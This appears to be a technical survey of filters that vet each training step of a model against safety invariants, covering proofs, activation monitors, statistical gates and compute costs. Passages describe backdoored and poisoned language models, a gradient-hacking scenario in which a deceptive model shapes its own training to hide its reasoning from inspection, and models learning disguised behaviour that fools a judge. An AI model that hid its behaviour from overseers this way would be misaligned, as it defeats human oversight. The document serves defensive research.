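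A single training step usually changes the network only slightly, so these methods should suit an update filter better than most of their intended uses. The proof-reuse method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) would not work, though. It reuses combinations of cases that it has already ruled out, but only for new questions about the same network, and every accepted step produces a different network.

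Another option is to make training preserve the proof. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) keeps a certificate for each proved property and uses the certificates to guide retraining. Each certificate constrains the values in every layer, and someone else can check it one layer at a time without repeating the whole proof. The paper's running examples are a collision-avoidance network and a classifier of handwritten digits, so network size also limits this approach.

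### Proofs that cover every nearby set of weights

A verifier normally holds the weights fixed and lets the input vary. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the reverse. They hold a set of test inputs fixed and search for a region of weights in which the model always meets a required standard, such as a minimum accuracy. In their definition, a region *T* is safe if

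the average of φ(θ, *x*, *y*) is at most δ for every θ in *T*

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct answer, φ for a score on which lower is better, and δ for the worst acceptable average.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both equal to 3, and computes a score of *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ for a certain input. The score is 9, and the developer requires at least 6. If each weight may move by up to 1, the lowest possible score is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. Every update that keeps both weights between 2 and 4 therefore meets the requirement, and the filter can check the weights against these limits without running the model. However, it will wrongly reject some updates, such as one that raises only *w*₁ to 5, because they exceed the limits even though they keep the score above 6.

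For real networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each weight an interval, calculate the resulting range of outputs layer by layer, and widen the intervals as far as the required standard allows. The proof then covers any update that keeps the weights inside these intervals, whatever data produced it. Because the intervals stay fixed, small losses can't accumulate over thousands of steps, as they can when each step has its own tolerance.

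However, the guarantee concerns average performance on inputs like those in the test set, with a correction for the set's limited size. A targeted attack can leave that average almost unchanged. The calculated ranges also grow looser with depth, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In experiments on color images, the researchers trained the whole network on the first task and only its last layer on later ones. They also obtained useful guarantees for classifiers of hate speech and of multilingual reviews, but none of these experiments covered full training of a large language model.

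*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The method certifies a region of weights in which the model avoids actions labeled unsafe, and then confines later learning to that region.

### Inside the model

White-box checks compare the copy's weights or activations (the values each layer passes to the next) with those of the reference model. They work on much larger models than formal proofs do, but passing one establishes much less than a proof would.

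Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the difference between a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning,

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before)

They break this matrix down into directions, ordered by how strongly the change acts along each one, and keep the 20 strongest for each of two matrices per layer. The idea is that these directions correspond to whatever the model learned in fine-tuning, including a backdoor. While the fine-tuned model is in use, their monitor measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction. It records the normal range and flags any input whose measurements fall outside it.

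In nine setups with backdoored language models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of responses to inputs containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about that topic.

The monitor flags suspicious inputs to a finished model, whereas an update filter has to judge training steps. The monitor may also need the accumulated effect of many poisoned examples, since the strongest directions in a single large batch will probably reflect the honest majority. Checking during training has one advantage, which is that the poisoned batch should contain the trigger. A filter could therefore run the batch through the copy and look for unusual activations, though Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

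Activations can also reveal what a model has learned even when the input is unrelated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

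But these models had trained on data with a single theme, and most of the trace disappeared when the researchers mixed in unrelated text. Unrelated data also masks poison scattered thinly through a large, varied dataset, so the method is probably better at detecting fine-tuning with one hidden purpose than a few bad examples in a batch.

An exploratory experiment with two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion weights, gives more hope of detecting diluted poison. Researchers fine-tuned the models on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad, then compared their activations on a set of prompts with those of a model fine-tuned only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations shifted 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they shifted 45% as far. But language models judging the answers to open-ended questions found almost nothing wrong until all the advice was bad.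 Questions optimized to expose the problem lowered that threshold to 50%.

The gap between the two kinds of check is large, but it is unclear how much of it a filter could use. Two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ somewhat, and the experiment gives no figure for that difference. A developer with untrusted data also has no clean model to compare against. The developer could use the model from before fine-tuning, but the difference would then include everything the new model had learned, good and bad.

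A probe makes the measurement more specific by turning activations into a score for one trait. One kind of probe is a persona vector. To make one for malice, a developer averages the model's activations when it acts maliciously and subtracts the average when it does not. The result is a direction, and the filter can reject a step that moves the copy's activations too far along it. A step that passes has barely changed this one score. The filter does not check traits that have no probe, and a probe built on an old model may measure something slightly different in a new one.

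Zhong and Raghunathan show how a probe can miss a backdoor. They studied a model that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and built probes from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one asking for cheerful words and one asking for curses. The probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, whereas a direction taken from the weight difference could.

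Researchers have long suggested using such tools throughout training. *Gradient hacking*, an early forum post, describes a deceptive model that influences its own training to keep its harmful behavior but remove the detectable reasoning behind it before a final inspection. The post recommends checking throughout training and suggests comparing the model before and after each step. These comparisons would at least preserve evidence that later steps might erase.

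### Approval by an earlier checkpoint

All of these checks require the developer to decide in advance what to measure. *Consent-Based RL*, another forum post, proposes leaving more of the judgment to an earlier checkpoint of the model. During reinforcement learning, this checkpoint reads each episode, a record of the model's attempt at a task, and decides whether the model should train on it. In the post's example, a delivery robot earns a high reward for speed by driving over pedestrians, and the checkpoint rejects the episode.

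The saved checkpoint does not change, so its standards cannot drift as the model trains. The post suggests using several checkpoints from different stages of training and sending cases where they disagree to a person. These disagreements would also help show when the model's judgment began to change.

Unlike an update filter, this procedure evaluates the data rather than the updated copy, so it could miss an episode that looks harmless but has a bad effect, as the examples of harmless-looking poison showed. The post proposes studying this by having the judge predict which traits an episode would reinforce, then training on the episode to check the prediction. It offers no experimental results. It also acknowledges that an old checkpoint may lack concepts the new model has learned, and so may approve driving into a box without recognizing that a person is inside.

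A commenter objected that the procedure gives the model an incentive to make its outputs look good to the judge. Discarding bad episodes instead of punishing them does not remove this problem. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful episodes are blatant and 10 are well disguised, and the judge catches 90% of the blatant ones but only 10% of the disguised ones. Nine of each kind get through, so disguised episodes go from a tenth of the harmful behavior the model produces to half of the harmful behavior it learns from. If this continues, the model will tend to produce more disguised episodes, and the judge will catch a smaller share of the harmful ones.

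Another commenter thought the risk depended on the task. A delivery robot has little opportunity to influence a judge by how it drives, while a language model produces text that could persuade one.

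## How far can an accept-or-reject decision be trusted?

A test on a finite check set only estimates how a model behaves, and an update filter acts on thousands of these estimates in one training run, so it will discard some harmless updates and accept some harmful ones. The number of errors depends on the size of the check set, the choice of reference model, and how often the filter reuses the same inputs.

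### The noise in one measurement

Suppose a filter sends 1,000 harmful requests to the copy and counts how often the copy complies. If the true failure rate is 5%, the count still varies with the choice of requests. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of requests. If the filter tests the old model on 1,000 different requests, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 1 point. One training step usually changes the failure rate by far less.

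Testing both models on the same requests removes much of this noise, because a request that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Only the requests on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the copy fails six that the old model passed and passes four that the old model failed. The measured rise in the failure rate is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √10/1,000, or 0.3 percentage points.

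This pairing helps only if the two models tend to fail on the same requests. Language models usually choose their words at random, according to the probabilities they compute. If a model has a 5% chance of failing each request, independently on each run, two runs of the same model will give different results on 9.5% of requests (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and pairing brings no benefit. The filter can avoid this randomness by comparing the probabilities or by having both models always choose the most probable word.

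Even then, very small changes usually go undetected. If a step turns only one request in 10,000 from a pass into a failure, about nine out of ten check sets of 1,000 requests will show no change.

### Two kinds of error

A higher tolerance makes the filter reject fewer harmless steps but accept more harmful ones. In the paired example, a tolerance of 0.7 points would reject about 1% of harmless steps, and a harmful step would have to raise the failure rate by about 1.4 points for the filter to catch it nine times out of ten. With separate requests for each model, keeping false rejections at 1% would require a tolerance of 2.3 points, and a harmful step would have to raise the failure rate by about 3.7 points to be caught as often.

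Each additional invariant adds false alarms. Ten independent tests that each reject 1% of harmless steps together reject almost 10%. The designer can loosen every tolerance to compensate, but then each test misses more harmful steps.

When poisoned steps are rare, most rejections can be mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training steps are poisoned, and the filter catches nine of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones. It then rejects about 109 steps, of which only about 8% are poisoned, so a single rejection is weak grounds for quarantining a contributor.

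False acceptances also accumulate. A filter that accepts 0.1% of harmful steps will accept about 10 of the first 10,000 harmful steps. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the long-run problem as two conditions. Over an endless series of updates, the false acceptance rates must have a finite sum, and the filter must keep accepting useful updates indefinitely. A training run is finite, so a small constant false acceptance rate may be tolerable if no single accepted step can do serious damage.

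### Small losses that accumulate

Suppose every step raises the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points. If the filter compares each model with the previous one and tolerates an increase of 1 point, it accepts every step, and after 5,000 steps the failure rate has risen by 50 points. If it instead compares each model with a fixed reference model and tolerates an increase of 2 points, it stops the run after about 200 steps. A sampling error of half a point would move the stop to somewhere between step 150 and step 250.

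The fixed reference works because the total damage grows with every step until it exceeds the noise. However, the developer cannot tell from a rejection which steps did the damage. The filter rejects step 201, although that step is no worse than the 200 accepted before it. From then on, the filter rejects every step that does not recover some of the loss, including harmless ones, so the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

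Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, proved the difference for systems in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt. Their rule accepts a revision if the average score rises by a set margin and no category of tasks falls more than η below its reference score. If the reference is the starting version, then with high probability every accepted version satisfies

current score ≥ starting score − η − 2ε

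in every category, where ε is the largest error in any estimate. The number of accepted revisions does not appear in this limit. If the reference is the previous version, *k* revisions can lower a category by *k* × η. The required gain in the average restricts how many revisions can pass, but an update filter usually has no such requirement, because most useful training steps bring no measurable gain.

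To protect later gains as well, Hamm and Zhang also tested using the best score so far in each category as the reference, with the same limit on how far a score may fall below it. A lucky measurement can set this reference above the model's true performance, which makes the gate too strict afterward. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) reduces this risk by replacing an old reference only when a statistical test shows that the new model is at least as good.

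Hamm and Zhang simulated systems with six categories and 300 proposed changes per run. When changes that helped one category often hurt another, comparing each change with the previous version let some category fall more than 20 points below its starting score in 20–58% of runs. This happened in under 1% of runs when the reference was either the starting version or the best scores. The best-score rule also produced the smallest overall improvement, because it rules out giving up a gain in one category for a larger gain in another.

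They then had a small language model revise prompts for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. Under two rules that checked only the average score, at least one category fell by more than 20 points during 13 of 30 runs, although the average was above its starting value each time. By the end of every run the loss had shrunk to less than 20 points, so a final test would have missed the larger drop. Such temporary losses matter most for a model that people use while it is still learning. The experiment showed no drift when changes were compared with the previous version, probably because each run accepted only about four changes.

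### Using the same check set again

Each decision lets a little information about the check set influence the model, because the filter favors steps that happen to look good on those inputs. After many decisions, the model may do better on the check set than on other inputs, even though it never trained on the check set. A stricter filter widens this gap faster. If the noise follows a normal distribution, rejecting half of all harmless steps inflates the check-set result about 30 times as much per accepted step as rejecting 1% of them.

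Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set (examples reserved for testing) can inflate measured accuracy. They generated examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples into training and holdout sets of 10,000 each, kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

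Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each test reveals. It takes the same measurement on the training set and the holdout set. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results, and the developer needs a new holdout set. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the experiment, although the researchers used smaller parameter values than their proof requires.

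An update filter reveals very little because each test produces only an acceptance or a rejection. Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, relies on the small number of histories these decisions can produce when one outcome is rare. A run of 10,000 decisions with at most *k* rejections has no more than 10,001ᵏ possible histories. A check set that gives reliable estimates for all these histories is safe to reuse.

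Hamm and Zhang derive a sample size from this kind of count. They limit the number of acceptances, which are the rare outcome in their setting, but the same argument works for rejections. For one invariant measured on two models, the number of check inputs is

*n* = (*k* ln(*T* + 1) + ln(4*T*/δ)) / (2ε²)

where *T* is the number of decisions and δ is the chance that any estimate is wrong by more than ε. Take 10,000 decisions, a 5% chance of error and an accuracy of 5 points. If the filter never rejects anything, so that the check set never influences training, 2,700 inputs are enough. If it rejects 100 steps, the formula requires about 187,000. Thresholdout's requirement grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of its budget, but it starts from much larger constants. The formula also assumes that whoever supplies the training data learns nothing about the check set except the decisions.

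These are worst-case figures, and reuse often seems to do less harm in practice. Researchers had reused the test images of ImageNet, an image collection, for almost a decade. When researchers built a new test set, they found little or no overfitting to the old one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attributes this partly to how similar the models were. On average, pairs of ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models tend to benefit from the same lucky inputs, so a model is less likely to be selected because of luck. The models before and after one training step are even more similar, so an update filter should overfit much more slowly than the formula allows.

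A very small check set remains risky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. The final score exceeded accuracy on other items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Or's update filter also used 16 fixed examples, but it tolerated small losses, which selects less strongly than requiring a gain. A sensible precaution is to draw the check inputs from a larger private pool and to keep a separate test set that never affects a decision.

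### Limiting the share of bad updates

Several research groups published statistical acceptance gates in 2026, mostly for AI systems that improve themselves. These gates accept or reject changes much larger than one gradient step, such as a revised prompt, a new workflow or a complete round of robot training.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of bad updates among those the gate accepts. Their gate, TRUST, guarantees that

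the expected value of (bad accepted updates / all accepted updates) ≤ *q*

where a bad update lowers the system's true score by at least a tolerance ε, and *q* is a limit the developer sets in advance.

TRUST tests each candidate with a series of bets. An evidence score starts at 1, rises when the candidate matches or beats the current version on a task, and falls when it does clearly worse. If the candidate is bad, the expected score never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate accepts a candidate as soon as its score reaches a threshold, without running further tests. It sets each threshold by allocating part of an overall error budget. Every acceptance makes later thresholds easier to reach, because the guarantee limits the share of accepted candidates that are bad, not their number.

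Reusing tasks makes bad candidates look better, so TRUST subtracts a correction proportional to the number of tasks it has probably used before. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

The TRUST gate was tested on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks with two language models, in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. The baseline was a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher test score. On average, 45.59% of the updates the greedy gate accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Two stricter gates were designed to prevent even one false acceptance in a whole run. One accepted no updates and the other accepted three.

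The final scores differed much less. The systems improved by an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate, which did better in two of the six settings. Many of the greedy gate's mistakes evidently did little lasting harm, and it accepted 38–60% of the real improvements, compared with 11–21% for TRUST. Greedy acceptance can do worse when few real improvements are available. In *PACE* (2026), a system built on a small language model accepted about 15 apparent improvements and ended below its starting accuracy.

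Limiting the share of bad updates protects only partly against poisoning, because if 1% of 10,000 accepted steps are bad, the model has still taken 100 bad steps. TRUST also compares each candidate with the current version, so losses smaller than ε can accumulate. In the experiments, ε was 10 points and *q* was 30%, which would be very loose for a safety property.

A developer can also measure what share of the accepted updates were bad. *BRIDGE* (2026), a gate for model updates with a clinical evaluation, does this on a locked reference set that plays no part in the decisions. Even if such an audit found no false improvements among 60 independent accepted updates, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of false improvements would be about 5%.

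*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) provides the evidence closest to training, testing a gate on small edits to a model's weights. With 10% of the labels wrong, 17.8% of the edits proposed with the gate made worse decisions than the shared rule, compared with 28.0% without it. The gate did not raise overall accuracy. Random label errors are also easier to average out than examples chosen by an attacker.

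### When a gate stops useful learning

The procedure at the start of this report accepts a step if its measured loss is within the tolerance. A cautious designer could instead require statistical proof that the true loss is within the tolerance. When the evidence is weak, this stricter gate rejects almost every step.

Ma and Wu calculated how much evidence two such gates need. In their example, the gate makes three comparisons, tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points on old tasks, and allows a 5% chance of any wrong acceptance over the whole run. Suppose the new model gives the same result as the old one in every test. A gate based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible results, needs 4,229 paired trials per comparison to establish that the loss is within the tolerance. A gate that counts how often the two models' results differ needs only 117, because a loss of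 5 points or more would very probably have produced at least one difference by then.

Both gates were tested on a simulated robot that learned to push objects. Its ten tasks differed in how easily the object moved. In each of 32 runs, the robot started with two tasks and learned the other eight one at a time, which gave 256 proposed updates in total. With 2,000 test attempts available per update, the paired gate accepted 81 updates (31.6%) and the Hoeffding gate accepted none. With 20,000 attempts, the paired gate accepted 229 and the Hoeffding gate still accepted none.

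In a second experiment, the gate's decisions affected what the robot learned next. The table shows the average success rate across all ten tasks at the end, with 2,000 test attempts per update.

| Training and acceptance rule | Final success |
|---|---|
| No updates after the first two tasks | 31.4% |
| Hoeffding gate | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 59.6% |
| Accept every update trained on old and new tasks | 100% |
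| Accept every update trained on the new task only | 28.1% |

When training included examples from old tasks, a method called replay, the robot learned best by accepting every update. None of those updates damaged an old skill, so a gate could only hinder learning. Without replay, nearly every update damaged old skills, and accepting all of them left the robot slightly worse than if it had stopped learning. A gate's value therefore depends on how often the proposed updates are harmful. Ma and Wu used no poisoned data, and their simulation was deliberately simple.

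Other robot experiments favor gating. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that revised a robot agent's supporting software. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. In another simulated system, the success rate reached 73.8% when the robot adopted only verified improvements and 65.8% when it adopted new versions on a fixed schedule.

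Proof is much harder to get for single gradient steps. If the gate compares each step with the previous model and tolerates a loss of 0.01 points, even Ma and Wu's paired test needs about 60,000 trials per comparison, and the two models' results must match in every one. Comparing each step with a fixed reference model allows a tolerance of several points, so the test needs far fewer trials at first. As training continues, the current model's results differ from the reference's more often, and the test needs more trials again.

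## What does checking cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

Checking can take anywhere from a few percent of a training step's compute to dozens of times the compute of the whole step. This depends mainly on the size of the check set relative to the training batch, and on whether the filter tests the batch as a whole or each example separately.

### The basic arithmetic

Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. A forward pass, which computes the output, therefore takes about 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4 more. A training step thus costs about 6 operations per weight per token, while a check that only measures loss on existing text costs about 2. For a training batch of *B* tokens and a check set of *C* tokens,

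cost of check / cost of training step = 2*C* / 6*B* = *C* / 3*B*

The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio is the same for small and large models. The table uses a check set of 500,000 tokens. The large batch contains 1,000 sequences of 4,000 tokens each.

| What the filter tests | Operations per weight, training step | Operations per weight, checks | Checks relative to step |
|---|---|---|---|
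| A batch of 4 million tokens | 24 million | 1 million | 4% |
| A fine-tuning batch of 5,000 tokens | 30,000 | 1 million | 33 times |
| Each of the 1,000 sequences in the large batch | 24 million | 1 billion | 42 times |

These figures assume the old model's results are still available from the last accepted step. If the filter uses new check inputs each time, it has to run both the old and new models on them, which doubles the compute needed to check a whole batch.

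Even the first case can require a lot of compute if the check set is larger. A filter that rejects 100 of 10,000 steps needs about 187,000 inputs under the worst-case formula in the previous section. Running them once, at 100 tokens each, would take more than one and a half times the compute of the large training step.

### What the formula leaves out

A 32-bit copy of the old weights and both of Adam's averages takes 12 bytes per weight, or 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. The software can avoid copying the averages by updating them only after the new weights pass the check.

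Memory is a smaller problem with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained about 21 million added weights for a model with 8 billion, so a copy of them takes little space. But LoRA skips part of the backward pass, which reduces a training step to about 4 operations per weight per token. The same check on the 5,000-token batch then takes 50 times as much computation as the step.

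Checks that generate text are slower than the operation count suggests. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once to measure loss, but to measure a refusal rate it has to write answers one token at a time, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes in sequence. Classifying the answers takes additional compute. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied 150 fine-tuned checkpoints because of doubts that safety tests on randomly sampled answers were repeatable. If a filter needs five answers per request to get a stable result, generation takes five times as much compute.

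Checking also interrupts training, because the next step can't start until the check finishes. Separate processors can run the check while training continues, but if it fails, the steps taken in the meantime must be discarded. Rejections waste computation in either case. If the filter rejects a share *r* of steps, each accepted step takes on average 1/(1 − *r*) times as much computation, which is about 1% more when *r* is 1% and twice as much when *r* is 50%.

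### Estimating the effect from gradients

Testing every example separately would be far too slow, but gradients give a cheap estimate of each example's effect. If *g* is the gradient of the training loss, *h* the gradient of the check loss and *η* the learning rate, then for a small step of ordinary gradient descent

change in check loss ≈ −*η* (*g* · *h*)

The inner product *g* · *h* multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two weights and the check gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) gives an inner product of 3, so training on it should lower the check loss. An example with gradient (−2, 1) gives −3, so training on it should raise the check loss.

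Because the batch gradient is an average, the estimate divides into one contribution per example. The filter needs to compute *h* only once per step, at about 6 operations per weight per check token. For a whole batch, the shortcut takes three times as much compute as a direct test. For testing the 1,000 sequences separately, though, it takes about 12.5% of the compute of a training step plus the inner products, while direct testing takes as much compute as 42 training steps.

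Computing 1,000 gradients one by one would still be slow, because processors work efficiently only on many examples at once. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, get all the inner products from a single backward pass. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For example *i*, the gradient of that matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input *aᵢ* and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, *bᵢ*. An outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The inner product of this gradient with that of a check example *c* is simply

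(*aᵢ* · *a꜀*) × (*bᵢ* · *b꜀*)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each gradient has about 17 million entries, but this formula needs only two inner products of vectors with 4,096 entries each. The backward pass already produces all four vectors if the software adds the check examples to the training batch. The software adds up the results for all layers, then reuses the stored vectors to compute an update from the accepted examples alone. For text, the calculation has to cover pairs of tokens, so it saves less computation on long sequences.

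GREATS uses the same estimate of each example's effect, but to select useful training data rather than to enforce invariants. It keeps the half of each batch that should lower the check loss most. On a small language model, it processed 71.3 examples per second, compared with 76.2 for normal training and 4.2 when it computed every gradient separately. Wang, Mittal and colleagues add up the estimates over a whole run to value each piece of training data. After excluding the most extreme fifth of cases, they found the estimated change in loss was usually within 10% of the true change.

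They also found that about 16% of the texts in the Pile, a public collection that had already been cleaned several times, had a negative total value. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, so many of them were probably unhelpful. Others may have differed from the check set without being harmful. A filter that rejected every example with a negative estimate would discard a lot of ordinary data.

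Chen and colleagues tested how well such methods remove bad examples. They replaced 20% of the responses in a fine-tuning dataset with responses to other prompts, and each method kept half of every batch. Of the examples GREATS kept, 9.8% were corrupted, so it kept about a quarter of all corrupted examples. Their own method, LOOM, kept about one in eleven. Both methods also discarded at least 40% of the clean examples, because they had to drop half of each batch.

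LOOM compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of the others in the batch, so it needs no check set. It added 5.4% to the time per step. This works for random errors because they have little in common with the rest of the batch, but deliberate poison may consist of many similar examples that make each other look normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for near-duplicates and warn that LOOM could give too little weight to minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints.

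### Reweighting instead of rejecting

An older method, from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), used the same inner product to decide how much each example should count. Every example in a batch started with a weight of zero. The method calculated a look-ahead step and measured how the loss on a small clean dataset would change if each example's weight rose slightly. Examples that would lower the loss got a positive weight in proportion to their effect, and the others stayed at zero. The method then scaled the weights to add up to one and took the real step. If every example would have raised the loss, all weights stayed at zero and the batch had no influence on that step, much as if a filter had rejected it.

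Ren and colleagues proved that the loss on the clean data never rises under this procedure if the loss is smooth enough, the learning rate is small enough and every step uses the whole clean dataset. The proof covers only ordinary gradient descent. The method took about three times as long as normal training.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later variant that learns a function for converting an example's training loss into a weight. This function could miss poison that the model learns easily, such as the refusal examples discussed earlier.

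### When the estimate fails

The gradient estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as steps get larger. Suppose a model has one weight, currently 1, and the check loss is the square of that weight, so the gradient is 2. If each of several training examples would lower the weight by 1, the estimated reduction in loss is 2 per example. Training on one example reduces the loss by only 1, from 1 to 0. Training on two moves the weight to −1 and brings the loss back to 1, and training on three moves it to −2 and raises the loss to 4. The three examples are harmful together, even though each is helpful according to the estimate.

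A second-order estimate includes the curvature of the loss and the interactions between examples. In experiments by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, it reduced the typical error to below 4% but roughly doubled the training time. GREATS uses a cruder correction that takes much less computation.

A training step's effect on safety checks can be especially hard to estimate from gradients, because a model that already behaves well has almost no gradient on them. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses 99% of the time. If a step reduces that probability to 50%, the loss on refusing rises by 0.68. A linear estimate from the gradient at 99% gives a rise of only 0.05, assuming the model's internal score for refusing falls in proportion to the step. It seems safer to use gradients to find suspicious examples, then directly test a copy of the model with the step applied before accepting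 it.

Adam causes a different error because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the training gradient is (10, −1) and the check gradient is (1, 1). Their inner product is 9, so the estimated check loss falls. If the recent gradient sizes are 100 and 1, Adam changes the training direction to (0.1, −1). The inner product is now −0.9, so the check loss rises.

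*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this division. On a model trained with Adam, the corrected estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single examples. For the uncorrected estimates, different parts of the paper give correlations of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84, so it is unclear how much the correction helps. Wang, Mittal and colleagues had used uncorrected estimates with a variant of Adam and still found useful results.

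A fast version of the correction kept 95% of normal training speed on a model with 124 million weights and used almost no extra memory. Computing each example's Adam update separately was 3.6 times slower than normal training. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.7% extra compute for a selection method that accounts for the optimizer. The method also works with Muon, a newer optimizer that transforms whole matrices of gradients.

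### Finding the bad part of a batch

When a batch fails, the filter can discard all of it or search for the part that caused the failure. Suppose one of 1,024 examples is bad. The filter computes a step from half of them and tests it. If the step fails, the bad example is in that half; if not, it is in the other half. The filter then splits the half with the bad example in the same way. After ten tests, only the bad example is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

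With the 4-million-token batch and the 500,000-token check set, the ten checks take about as much compute as 0.4 training steps. The software also has to recompute gradients for 512 examples, then 256, and so on, which adds about one more step of compute. Checking all 1,024 examples separately would take about 43 steps of compute. But a single wrong result can send the search into the wrong half of the examples. If each check is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

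Halving also works poorly when the harm comes from many examples together. Suppose 100 of the examples each raise a measured failure score by 1, and the filter allows a rise of up to 60. The full batch fails, but if each half contains 50 of these examples and each example keeps its original share of the update, both halves pass. If the filter then accepted the halves one after the other, comparing each with the previous model, the score would still rise by the full 100. If the update were instead averaged over each half, each example's share would double, so both halves would fail and the search would have to continue in both.

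If a batch fails the check but both of its halves pass, the simplest safe rule is to discard the whole batch. Grouping examples by source, as Baracaldo and colleagues did in their experiments, may help if the harmful examples share a source.

### Testing less often

The filter can also check the model every *k* steps and restore the last checkpoint that passed if the check fails. With the 5,000-token batch, checking every 100 steps reduces the compute used for checking from 33 times that of training to 33% of it. But a failed check discards 100 steps, most of which may have been harmless.

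If one check costs as much as *c* training steps, and a share *p* of steps causes a rejection, the extra cost per step is roughly

*c*/*k* + *pk*

The first term covers the checks and the second covers the discarded steps. The total is lowest when *k* is √(*c*/*p*), which is about 180 steps if *c* = 33 and one step in 1,000 is bad. Checks and discarded work add about 40% to the compute needed for training. This assumes that bad steps are rare and occur independently. An attacker who could place one bad example in every interval could stop training.

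Waiting several steps before checking can also make damage easier to detect. Adam spreads a batch's effect over many steps. With common settings, about 10% of the effect occurs in the first step and 88% within 20 steps, so a check immediately after one step may miss most of the harm. The model remains unverified between checks, though, so a system that learns while people use it should serve only the last approved version.

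### Cheap tests first

Checks for infinite gradients and unusually large updates take almost no compute, so a filter can run them at every step. But they save little compute if every step that passes still gets the full check, because most steps are harmless and will pass.

The filter could instead run the full check only on steps flagged by a test that uses little compute. If this first test flags 5% of steps, the average compute for checking the fine-tuning batch falls from 33 times that of the training step to about 1.7 times. But if the first test flags 80% of harmful steps and the full check catches 90% of those, the two together catch only 72%. Checking some of the unflagged steps at random would catch a few more. Validators for Covenant-72B similarly save compute by testing only a sample of contributors.

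A less risky way to reduce computation is to start every check with a small part of the check set and continue only when the result is close to the tolerance. A filter that can stop early needs stricter statistical thresholds, because each extra look at the results is another chance for error.

### One test for a whole training job

Commercial fine-tuning services use the coarsest form of the filter, testing the model once at the end of a job. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers, and if a model exceeds any of them, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible.

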